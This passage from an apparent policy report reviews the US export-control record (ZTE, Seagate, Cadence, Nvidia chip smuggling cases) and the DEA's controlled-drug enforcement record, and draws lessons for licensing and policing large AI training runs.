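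## Export controls: the enforcement record

Export controls are a closer parallel than nuclear law to the problem of people who operate outside a licensing system. Since October 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, has required a license to send advanced AI chips to China. Most of the people charged with smuggling those chips never applied for one.

### Two tracks in one statute

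The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides both civil and criminal sanctions for the same list of unlawful acts, set out in *Penalties* (U.S. Code). The list includes any violation of the act or of a regulation, order or license issued under it.

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 (BIS, *Penalties*). It normally rises with inflation every year, but a government shutdown left officials without price data for October 2025, so the White House budget director told agencies to keep their existing figures (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). For large sales, the transaction's value determines the maximum, so a $10 million shipment carries a fine of up to $20 million.

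BIS can also revoke licenses and deny a company its export privileges for years, with the same effect on its suppliers as a temporary denial order.

The government doesn't have to prove willfulness for any of these civil sanctions. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted strict liability for civil penalties under an earlier export statute. A few of the listed acts do require knowledge. Under one clause, a bank that finances a shipment or a warehouse that stores it is liable only if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. An AI statute could use similar wording for cloud companies that host others' training runs.

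Criminal penalties require a willful violation, attempt or conspiracy. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and must forfeit the goods, any property used in the offense and the gross proceeds. BIS can then bar the person from exporting for up to 10 years. Prosecution mainly adds the possibility of prison to the civil penalties. For the $10 million shipment above, the act's maximum criminal fine is a twentieth of the civil maximum, although general sentencing law can raise it to twice the offender's gain.

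Senator Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a separate bill from his one on risk evaluation, would ban importing AI technology from China and exporting it to China. It would copy both enforcement tracks, applying the Export Control Reform Act's criminal penalties to willful violators and its civil penalties to all violators. The bill defines AI so broadly that it covers any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could include a spreadsheet. Because civil liability would be strict, a company could be fined for selling software that few people would consider AI.

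Another part of the bill would punish intentional AI research with Chinese institutions. A company could face a fine of up to $100 million and would forfeit every federal license, contract and grant it held. For a defense supplier, that forfeiture could cost much more than the fine.

### ZTE

BIS used nearly every sanction available to it against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and from 2010 to 2016 it sold equipment containing American parts to Iran without licenses. It also made shipments to North Korea. During the investigation it hid some of the sales from the forensic accountants that its own lawyers had hired.

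In March 2016 BIS restricted American sales to ZTE, then granted a reprieve within weeks while the company cooperated. A year later ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to export illegally, obstruction of justice and making a false statement. It accepted $1.19 billion in penalties from three federal departments. BIS suspended $300 million of that, along with a seven-year denial of export privileges, on condition that the company commit no further violations.

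ZTE had told BIS that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the scheme. But it didn't send most of them letters of reprimand until 2018, after BIS had asked for proof, and it had paid nearly all of them their full 2016 bonuses. In April 2018 BIS activated the denial order because ZTE had lied about the discipline. BIS didn't allege any new shipments to Iran, and it needed no trial because ZTE had agreed to the terms in advance.

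On May 9, less than four weeks after being cut off from its American suppliers, ZTE told investors that its main operations had ceased. It had been able to absorb the $892 million it paid for the original offenses, one of the largest export penalties in American history. It reportedly expected to lose at least $3.1 billion from the cutoff, about three and a half times as much.

The order was meant to run for seven years but lasted about three months. On May 13 President Trump, who was negotiating over trade with China, wrote that too many Chinese jobs had been lost and that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years. BIS lifted the order on July 13. The Senate had voted to restore it, but Congress dropped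 that provision from the final defense bill.

American companies also wanted relief. Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts maker of optical parts, earned about 30% of its 2017 revenue from ZTE. A regulator that cut off a leading AI developer would face similar pressure from chip makers, cloud companies and customers.

Three months of the denial order secured a second billion dollars from ZTE and a new board, which the 2017 fines had not, so the order was not a failure. But BIS could not control when it ended. The Chinese government could bypass the agency and bargain with the president, and other large companies could see that this had worked. A narrower order, such as one that cut ZTE off from parts for new products but let it maintain existing phone networks, would have done less damage and might have been easier to keep in place.

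### Seagate and Cadence

Two later cases show what determines whether a violation is handled criminally or administratively. In August 2020 BIS extended its controls to some foreign-made goods destined for Huawei, another Chinese telecoms company, if their production relied on certain American technology. Seagate's two main competitors in hard drives stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued, selling it more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, over the next 13 months.

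In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, then the largest purely civil penalty BIS had imposed, and accepted audits and a suspended five-year denial order. Its chief executive said the company had believed at the time that the sales were legal. That belief didn't affect civil liability, but it could have been a complete defense in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove willfulness, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

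Seagate's fine was about 14% of the $2.2 billion maximum. BIS estimated that it was more than twice the company's profit on the sales. By Becker's formula, a fine of exactly twice the profit deters a company only if it thinks its chance of being fined is above 50%.

Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, faced both criminal and administrative enforcement. In 2015, BIS had restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology because of the university's work on supercomputers with suspected nuclear uses. Cadence kept supplying the university through a front called Central South CAD Center, and some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. In July 2025, the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to settle with BIS. The combined total was $140 million after credits between the two cases.

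The Cadence case ended differently from the Seagate case because the false name gave prosecutors evidence of knowledge, which they lacked against Seagate. The total penalty was only about 3% of Cadence's 2024 revenue, and prosecutors announced no charges against individuals with the plea, which came about four years after the illegal sales ended. Combining the criminal and administrative tracks therefore brought a conviction and probation, but not a quick resolution or an especially large penalty.

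### The chip smuggling cases

Since 2025 prosecutors have concentrated on small companies and brokers, whom they can threaten with prison. In November 2025 they charged four people connected to Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled any real estate. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of 50 H200 chips and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. The charges include export violations, smuggling and money laundering, and prosecutors want to confiscate the 50 H200s.

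The next month officials announced Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more, and the chips and cash that investigators seized in the wider operation at over $50 million. Two other men face charges. One allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with labels for a fake company, SANDKYAN.

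The smuggled chips included H200s. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, and CyberScoop noted the tension. The change in licensing policy didn't excuse exports already made without a license, but it may make jurors less willing to treat such exports as a grave threat to the country.

The largest case has three defendants connected to Super Micro Computer, which builds AI servers: co-founder Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they steered $2.5 billion in servers to a front buyer in Southeast Asia, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May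 2025 alone.

If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, those weeks' shipments contained about 10,200 chips. That is roughly the size of the cluster in the earlier example, which passes 10^25 operations in 12 days.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Liaw denies the charges and Chang is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

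The fourth case in the table, in Georgia, concerns two server orders that never shipped. Each gap runs from the start of the alleged scheme to the charges or, in Hsu's case, to the guilty plea.

| Case | Hardware | Scheme began | Charges or plea | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; two shipments stopped | September 2023 | November 2025 | 26 months |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months |
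| Super Micro defendants, New York | $2.5 billion in servers bought; at least $510 million sent to China in under a month | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Thai front companies, Georgia | 1,250 servers ordered; none delivered | May 2023 | March 2026 | 34 months |

In the newest American case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on October 1, 2026. He allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026), and $176 million moved through wire payments (Dennis, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, 2026).

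EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (December 2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases. It mentions guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling against the government that excluded key evidence. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, almost four years after his scheme began.

Foreign prosecutors can help enforce American export controls only as far as their own laws allow. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly reached China. Breaking American export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied on other offenses, including breach of trust, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*.

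### Inspectors and dummy servers

The Super Micro indictment illustrates the risk of enforcing a compute limit by counting machines. When the company's compliance team audited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed it non-working copies of servers that were already in China. EconoTimes reports that the team recorded 2,107 servers.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

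An inspector who checks labels against a list can mistake a warehouse of empty boxes for a data center. Switching on a random sample of machines would have exposed these dummies, and so would sending each chip a coded message that only the real chip could answer. Both tests take more time and technical skill than reading labels, and an AI agency would have to pay for them.

Checks before delivery worked better in the Georgia case. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and certified that they weren't going to China. He later paid more than $20 million towards them. During a compliance review, the seller noticed that English had copied in a man whose company was Chinese, but nobody from the Thai buyer. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the end user and couldn't. The sale fell through, according to the U.S.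 Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

In April 2024 English allegedly tried to buy 500 more servers from the same seller, this time in the name of another Thai company. That order also failed, but prosecutors didn't charge him for almost two more years, during which he could have gone to a less careful supplier. Sellers can refuse a suspicious order within days, which suits a compute limit well, but only officials can stop the buyer from trying elsewhere.

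### Buyers who never held a license

Most of these schemes depend on an intermediary with no established business to lose. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, and it was inactive for ten years. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* describes how the company then began ordering controlled chips, using a vacant office suite with a fake address.

It didn't need its own money either. On January 15, 2025, a buyer's front company wired it $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on 2,400 chips, according to court documents described by The Wire China.

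BIS had no license to revoke, and it can't collect a fine from a company with no assets. It can deny export privileges to people who never held a license, and after a conviction it can extend the denial to related people and companies. But a broker can register another company in a friend's name in a day. Prison is the only penalty in the act that such brokers have much reason to fear, and only if they live where American agents can arrest them; Chang lives in Taiwan and is still free.

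The government can also make more buyers apply for licenses. Lui's shipments were labeled for Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those countries didn't need a license at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the servers left the United States. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require a license to export advanced chips to those two countries and to Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except when the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

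That exception may attract the next set of intermediaries. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Officials will have to check who owns a buyer as well as where its office is.

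A domestic limit on training would be harder to police than export controls in one respect. Chip smugglers have to get their goods across a border, where customs officers can open boxes and compare them with the paperwork. Someone assembling an unlicensed cluster in Ohio would use the same front companies but wouldn't face that inspection. But investigators could still search the cluster with a warrant, which they can't do once servers reach China.

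### What companies report about themselves

BIS learns about many violations from *voluntary self-disclosures*, in which a company reports its own breach before officials find it and gets a smaller penalty in return. Under guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, the starting penalty for an ordinary violation is up to half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed it, and up to the full value if it didn't. For an egregious violation, the starting penalty is up to half the legal maximum with disclosure and up to the full maximum without it.

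For an ordinary $10 million violation, disclosure therefore limits the starting penalty to $5 million instead of $10 million. A company that expected to pay the full amount in either case would save money by keeping quiet if it thought the chance of discovery was below 50%. To encourage disclosure, BIS deals with minor disclosures quickly, usually with a warning letter or no action, and since 2023 it has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a heavier penalty.

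The Justice Department's national security lawyers generally won't charge a company that promptly reports a willful violation, cooperates and fixes the cause, unless there are aggravating factors. A salesperson at MilliporeSigma, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, helped a customer pose as a university buyer to get biochemicals for shipment to China. The company reported the suspicious orders within a week of hiring outside lawyers. In 2024 the department prosecuted the salesperson and the customer and declined to charge the company.

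Voluntary disclosure works for companies like this because they have compliance staff, as well as a reputation and future sales to protect. It mostly reveals technical mistakes and the occasional rogue employee, and it would not have exposed Hao Global, which was never going to report itself.

### How many chips got through?

The record of prosecutions includes only smugglers who got caught, some of whom were careless. Stanley Yi Zheng, one of English's co-defendants, warned a partner in a text message not to mention China, then added, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence". Smugglers who kept their plans off their phones may never be indicted. Gregory Kehoe, the U.S. attorney in the Janford case, said he would be naive to call it an isolated incident, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

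Researchers and journalists have tried to estimate the rest. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on reported deals and other indirect evidence. The Financial Times (2025) examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion in Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. That figure is based only on what its reporters could trace.

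Hao Global's Lenovo order was for 2,400 chips valued at $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. At that price, the chips in CNAS's median estimate for the year would be worth roughly $3.2 billion, and the $160 million that Hao Global spent or tried to spend would buy about 7,000 chips.

If prosecutors eventually traced 7,000 of the chips smuggled in 2024, that would be 70% of the trade if the true total was 10,000, 5% if it was 140,000 and 2% if it was 350,000. The same cases could therefore reflect excellent or very poor enforcement. The low end looks less plausible since the Super Micro indictment, because one network allegedly moved about 10,000 chips in less than a month, though that was in 2025.

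BIS has few people to look for the rest. It has a little over 500 employees, and in 2025 it reportedly had one officer to carry out checks across Southeast Asia, which most of these schemes ran through. Its whole budget, for licensing as well as enforcement, was $191 million in fiscal 2024 and about $235 million in fiscal 2026, each less than half the value of the servers shipped in those few weeks.

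More money would probably produce more cases, but Congress can't tell from the number of cases whether smuggling has fallen. Prosecutions have become more frequent since 2025, which could mean that investigators are catching a larger share, that the trade has grown, or both. Random checks would be a better measure. If BIS picked 500 exported servers at random each year, checked whether each was still with its declared buyer, and found 25 missing, it could estimate that about 5% of such servers had been diverted. The estimate would not cover servers that smugglers had shipped as "computer parts", because those would not be on the list BIS sampled from.

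## Controlled drugs: the enforcement record

American drug law uses both licensing and a criminal ban to control the same products. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, nobody may make, sell or prescribe a controlled drug without authority. Most of the people and companies with that authority get it by registering with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and about 1.7 million are registered. The act has applied both tools on a far larger scale than nuclear law or export controls have, and the results are discouraging for both.

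### Registrants and everyone else

Registered drug makers, wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors have to keep records, store their stock securely and admit inspectors. For the most strictly controlled drugs, DEA sets an annual quota on total production and gives each bulk manufacturer a share. A registrant that breaks the rules usually faces a warning letter, a settlement, a civil penalty, or the suspension or loss of its registration.

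People who deal in controlled drugs without a registration face prison. For a kilogram of heroin, the minimum sentence is 10 years and the maximum is life. Prosecutors can charge a registered doctor with the same trafficking offense only if the doctor acted outside their authority.

Doctors and pharmacies could register easily. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) reports that DEA inspected manufacturers and wholesalers before registering them, but rarely inspected doctors or pharmacies. If an applicant with a valid state license denied any past trouble, DEA approved the application without checking. Anyone who lost a registration could reapply the next day. One doctor who had lost his for serious misconduct moved to another state and got a new one, despite concerns from the DEA office that had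 revoked the first.

### Eight companies out of 1,400

Drug makers and wholesalers must report *suspicious orders* to the DEA, meaning orders that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart from a customer's normal pattern. If a small-town pharmacy that usually buys 5,000 oxycodone pills a month orders 50,000, the wholesaler should report it.

In 2008 DEA built a database for these reports. But the regulation required companies to send reports to DEA's local offices, which never entered them in it. The database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 companies, the ones that had agreed to report to headquarters. When the inspector general asked for the rest, DEA couldn't find them.

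A second database tracked shipments reported by about 1,100 companies. Some reported monthly and others quarterly, so analysts had to wait until the next year for complete data. DEA might not identify a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019.

Meanwhile, DEA raised the limit on how much oxycodone manufacturers could produce, from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013. It made its first large cut, of about a quarter, only in 2017. Between 2000 and 2017, opioid overdose deaths rose from about 3 per 100,000 people to 15, though heroin and illegal fentanyl, rather than prescription pills, caused much of the later increase.

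DEA also faced complaints from manufacturers, who blamed its late quota decisions for causing or worsening some drug shortages, according to GAO's *Controlled Substances*. An AI agency that capped the industry's total compute would face a similar problem, because it would have to judge how much of next year's demand was legitimate, largely from developers' own figures.

### The fall in suspensions

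The inspector general counted both immediate suspension orders, which are DEA's strongest administrative tool, and orders to show cause, the slower alternative. An order to show cause starts the process of revoking a registration, but the registrant can stay in business until that process ends.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
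| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

DEA issued more suspension orders in 2012 than in the next five years combined. Two large operations that DEA ran in Florida in 2011 and 2012 explain part of the drop. They targeted *pill mills*, clinics that hand out painkillers without a medical reason. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspension orders from 2010 to 2012, and for only one in the following five years. Without Florida, the average still fell from about 26 orders a year to about 8.

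Critics often blame the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, the 2016 law that tightened the "imminent danger" test. It passed both houses of Congress by unanimous consent, according to the National Law Review. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of DEA, said investigators could no longer meet the test if the harm was a year old by the time they presented the case.

But DEA's use of suspension orders had collapsed before the law passed, so the law can't have caused the original fall, though it may have made a recovery harder. Representative Peter Welch, one of the law's cosponsors, pointed out the timing at a hearing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which adds that he had received nearly $39,000 in campaign contributions from the drug industry.

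### Why DEA held back

One of DEA's senior lawyers cited a February 2012 court case over DEA's suspension of a Florida distribution center owned by Cardinal Health, one of the largest drug wholesalers. Cardinal Health's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2012) asked a federal court to block the suspension. The judge at first stopped DEA from enforcing it because the government hadn't shown how the center was an imminent threat. On February 29, after seeing more evidence, he let the suspension stand.

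DEA won, but the lawyer recalled the judge complaining that the agency was "cutting corners" in its cases. A DEA manager who worked on the case said the agency's use of suspension orders began to slow afterwards. Around the same time, DEA decided to focus on wholesalers and pharmacies, whose cases take more work than cases against individual doctors.

DEA's investigators and lawyers also worked badly together. Patterson called the relationship "toxic". In March 2015 investigators asked the lawyers to suspend a California doctor who was trading opioids for sex with three young addicted patients. The investigators had text messages and pictures, but the lawyers objected that the file had no prescriptions or patient records. The investigators then took the case to criminal prosecutors, and the doctor pleaded guilty and received 30 months in prison. DEA didn't issue a show-cause order until September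 2016. It had a lower standard of proof to meet than the prosecutors did, but this made no difference because its lawyers wanted documents that nobody had collected.

Headquarters judged local offices on whether they completed a fixed schedule of routine inspections. One office spent three years pursuing pharmacies that dispensed huge numbers of pills. It persuaded 134 registrants to give up their registrations and issued 24 show-cause orders, but a manager there felt her superiors just wanted the scheduled inspections done.

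DEA told the inspector general that the fall happened because prescriptions had declined nationwide, staff lacked training, and it had held off on suspensions that would have conflicted with criminal investigations. It also said that more registrants had voluntarily surrendered their registrations in the first few years. This last reason is somewhat persuasive, because a surrender closes a pharmacy just as an order does. The Press Herald quotes a defender of Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran DEA's diversion office until 2015, as calling him a scapegoat who had worked to save lives.

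Judges had good reason to demand strong evidence at the start of a suspension, because a pharmacy that had done nothing wrong could go out of business while waiting for DEA's final decision. In an earlier review, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that DEA took an average of 647 days to reach a final decision on suspension orders in 2008 and 459 days in 2012, against a goal of 180.

An AI agency could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what evidence a suspension requires. Its lawyers and inspectors could also rehearse the process on a mock case.

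### What the wholesalers paid

DEA reached repeated settlements with the same two wholesalers over failures to detect or report suspicious orders.

| Company | Year | Payment | Limit on registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson | 2008 | $13.25 million | None |
| McKesson | 2017 | $150 million | Four distribution centers suspended for limited periods |
| Cardinal Health | 2008 | $34 million | Earlier suspensions lifted |
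| Cardinal Health | 2012 | None | Lakeland, Florida, center barred from shipping controlled drugs for two years |
| Cardinal Health | 2016 | $44 million | None |

The payments total about $241 million. According to DEA, the Lakeland center was a repeat offender, since the agency had already suspended it once, in 2007.

McKesson was the fifth-largest company in the United States at the time of its second settlement. Bangor Daily News' *Largest US drug distributor to pay $150 million in opioid settlement* (2017) reports that it had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado and reported 16 of them as suspicious. The law then allowed a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each failure to report. If 1% of the Colorado orders were suspicious, the maximum penalty for that state alone would have been about $160 million. McKesson paid less than that, $150 million, to settle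 an investigation involving 12 federal districts, according to DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017). DEA investigators later told The Washington Post that they had wanted criminal charges and a fine of over $1 billion.

McKesson (2017) described the case as a disagreement about how to interpret DEA's reporting rules, and said it had settled in order to move on. Others in the industry also complained about the rules, which DEA had been promising to clarify for years, according to FDA Law Blog's *DEA Administrative Decisions* (2017). Wholesalers also pointed out that they couldn't see how much a pharmacy was buying from their competitors, but DEA could. Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that drug makers argued they had produced only as much as DEA allowed.

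The complaint about unclear rules is reasonable, but it can't explain a company finding only 16 suspicious orders among 1.6 million. The quota argument is weaker, because a quota limits total production and doesn't give anyone permission to fill a particular suspicious order. AI developers could similarly argue that any training run below a compute threshold must be safe because the government chose the threshold.

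In 2018 Congress raised the maximum penalty for opioid makers and wholesalers to $100,000 per failure and told DEA to build a proper central database of suspicious orders. McKesson, Cardinal and a third wholesaler later agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle lawsuits by states and local governments, far more than DEA's enforcement had cost them.

Prosecutors brought the first criminal charges against drug wholesalers only in 2019, after more than a decade of civil and administrative cases. One defendant was Laurence Doud, the former chief executive of a much smaller company, Rochester Drug Cooperative. He received 27 months in prison in 2023.

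### Purdue's two guilty pleas

Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Its prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. In 2007 an affiliate, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty to a felony for marketing the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other opioids. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors under the responsible corporate officer doctrine from *Park* and received probation and community service. The inspector general puts the combined fines at $634 million.

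A felony conviction can bar a drug company from selling to federal health programs. Purdue Pharma could keep selling to these programs because its affiliate pleaded guilty to the felony instead. A statute that automatically dissolves or disqualifies an AI company should therefore cover its affiliates too.

Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020, two of them conspiracies to pay illegal kickbacks. It also admitted that it had misled DEA for a decade after the first plea. It had claimed to have an effective program against diversion while marketing opioids to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to suspect, and it had given DEA misleading information to get larger quotas. Officials announced penalties of about $8.3 billion, but Purdue was bankrupt and couldn't pay most of that. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, had taken more than $10 billion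 out of the company between 2008 and 2017, about half of it for taxes.

Prosecutors charged no individuals in 2020, so no Purdue executive went to prison over either plea. But John Kapoor, who founded another opioid maker, Insys, was sentenced that year to five and a half years in prison for a scheme to bribe doctors to prescribe the company's fentanyl spray.

### Prescribers after *Ruan*

The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Ruan* requires prosecutors to prove that prescribers knew they were acting without authority or intended to. Within three months, defendants had cited it in at least 15 prosecutions across 10 states, KFF Health News found. A former U.S. attorney thought doctors had a "great chance" of overturning their convictions if the judge had kept the jury from considering a good-faith defense.

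Several prominent defendants won in court and then received the same sentences as before. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Mobile Pain Management Doctors Xiulu Ruan and John Patrick Couch Resentenced* (2024), an appeals court threw out some of the two doctors' convictions but upheld the most serious. A judge again sentenced Ruan to 21 years in prison and Couch to 20.

The decision also led to a new trial for Joel Smithers, a Virginia doctor (U.S. Department of Justice, *Martinsville Doctor Convicted of 467 Federal Counts of Drug Distribution*). The second jury acquitted him on nearly 400 counts (JoJack, 2025, *Martinsville doctor found guilty of 460+ counts of opioids distribution*) but convicted him on 467 others, and he was again sentenced to 40 years. Hieu Truong, a Houston pharmacist, also won a retrial and was convicted again (U.S. Department of Justice, *Pharmacist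 Convicted of Unlawfully Dispensing Controlled Substances*).

A federal strike force in Appalachia had convicted more than 60 defendants by early 2023 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Doctor Convicted of Illegal Distribution of Controlled Substances*, 2023). Later that year, the total was more than 84 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Doctor Convicted of Unlawfully Distributing Opioids*, 2023).

Enforcement appears to have shifted towards licensing more recently. In its annual announcements of health care fraud cases, the Justice Department listed 74 defendants charged over opioids and other controlled drugs in 2025 and 36 in 2026 (Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Second National Health Care Fraud Takedown of the Second Trump Administration*). The 2026 announcement included 928 DEA cases to revoke registrations, up from the 93 that DEA reported in 2025. These announcements don't cover every case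 and may count different periods. The drop in prosecutions could also reflect the fall in opioid prescriptions and the higher priority given to street fentanyl, both described in Bloomberg Law's *Strike Force Tests Relevance of a Trump-Era Bid to Fight Opioids* (2024).

Overall, the knowledge requirement hasn't protected doctors who prescribed on an enormous scale for cash. It may have protected less obvious offenders, but we can't tell because nobody publishes a count of the cases prosecutors decline to bring. Even before *Ruan*, only about 0.1% of practicing doctors faced criminal charges or administrative review over opioid prescribing between 1998 and 2006, according to a study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Prosecutions and Administrative Reviews Of Physicians*.

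### Do tougher penalties make drugs more expensive?

The law relies almost entirely on prison against unregistered dealers. Economists often judge the results by drug prices, because dealers should charge more when their work gets riskier, and higher prices should reduce use.

Suppose a dealer sells 10,000 doses a year at $20 each and faces a 5% annual chance of a two-year sentence. If he would accept a year in prison for $100,000, the risk costs him $10,000 a year, or $1 a dose. Doubling the chance of prison should add another dollar, or 5%, to the price.

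Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, note that the real prices of cocaine and heroin fell sharply over about 25 years, while a dealer's risk of incarceration rose at least fivefold. Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They conclude that prohibition itself keeps prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but they found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise them further. The studies were few and had serious problems, so they could have missed a modest effect.

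Prices for diverted pills fit the first half of that conclusion. A DEA official told the Senate that prescription opioids typically sell on the black market for five to ten times their retail price (Ashley 2017).

Research on sentencing also gives little support for longer prison terms. From 1986, federal sentencing law treated a gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine. *Mandatory minimum sentencing policies and cocaine use in the U.S., 1985–2013* found that crack use did not fall significantly after the change, although use of powder cocaine, which carried lighter penalties, did fall.

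Criminalizing frontier training could similarly keep out companies that want lawful customers and investors, even if a longer maximum sentence added little deterrence.

### The 1995 methamphetamine shutdown

The strongest evidence that drug enforcement can disrupt a market comes from a crackdown on methamphetamine ingredients. The drug is easy to make, but its main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, come from large chemical plants. In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients used by illegal producers nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the results in *The War on Drugs*.

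| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions involving amphetamines | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
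| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

If the price had peaked when purity was at its lowest, a gram of pure methamphetamine would have cost 13.5 times as much as before. Few drug operations have had nearly as large an effect, but producers soon found other suppliers.

Producers adapted as Congress tightened the rules. A 1988 law covered bulk powder, so producers bought tablets instead. Congress then restricted ephedrine tablets, and DEA's *Combination Ephedrine And Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* describes a dramatic change in ingredients soon after new record-keeping rules took effect in April 1994. Later laws exempted cold pills in blister packs, and producers used those.

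Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the number of methamphetamine labs fell by 36%. They found no rise in the drug's purity-adjusted price and no change in its use, probably because more of it came from Mexico. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that requiring a prescription for these medicines reduced the number of small labs without affecting prices.

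### From precursors to chips

Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the 1995 success to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A methamphetamine producer who lost a supplier needed only a few months to find another, whereas a new manufacturer of advanced chips needs years and many billions of dollars to start production.

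Chip makers can still adapt to the wording of a rule. After the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, the company designed the A800 and H800 for China with specifications just outside the limits. Officials closed that gap a year later. A rule based on a chip's overall usefulness for training would be harder to design around than a list of specifications, but harder for customs officers to apply.

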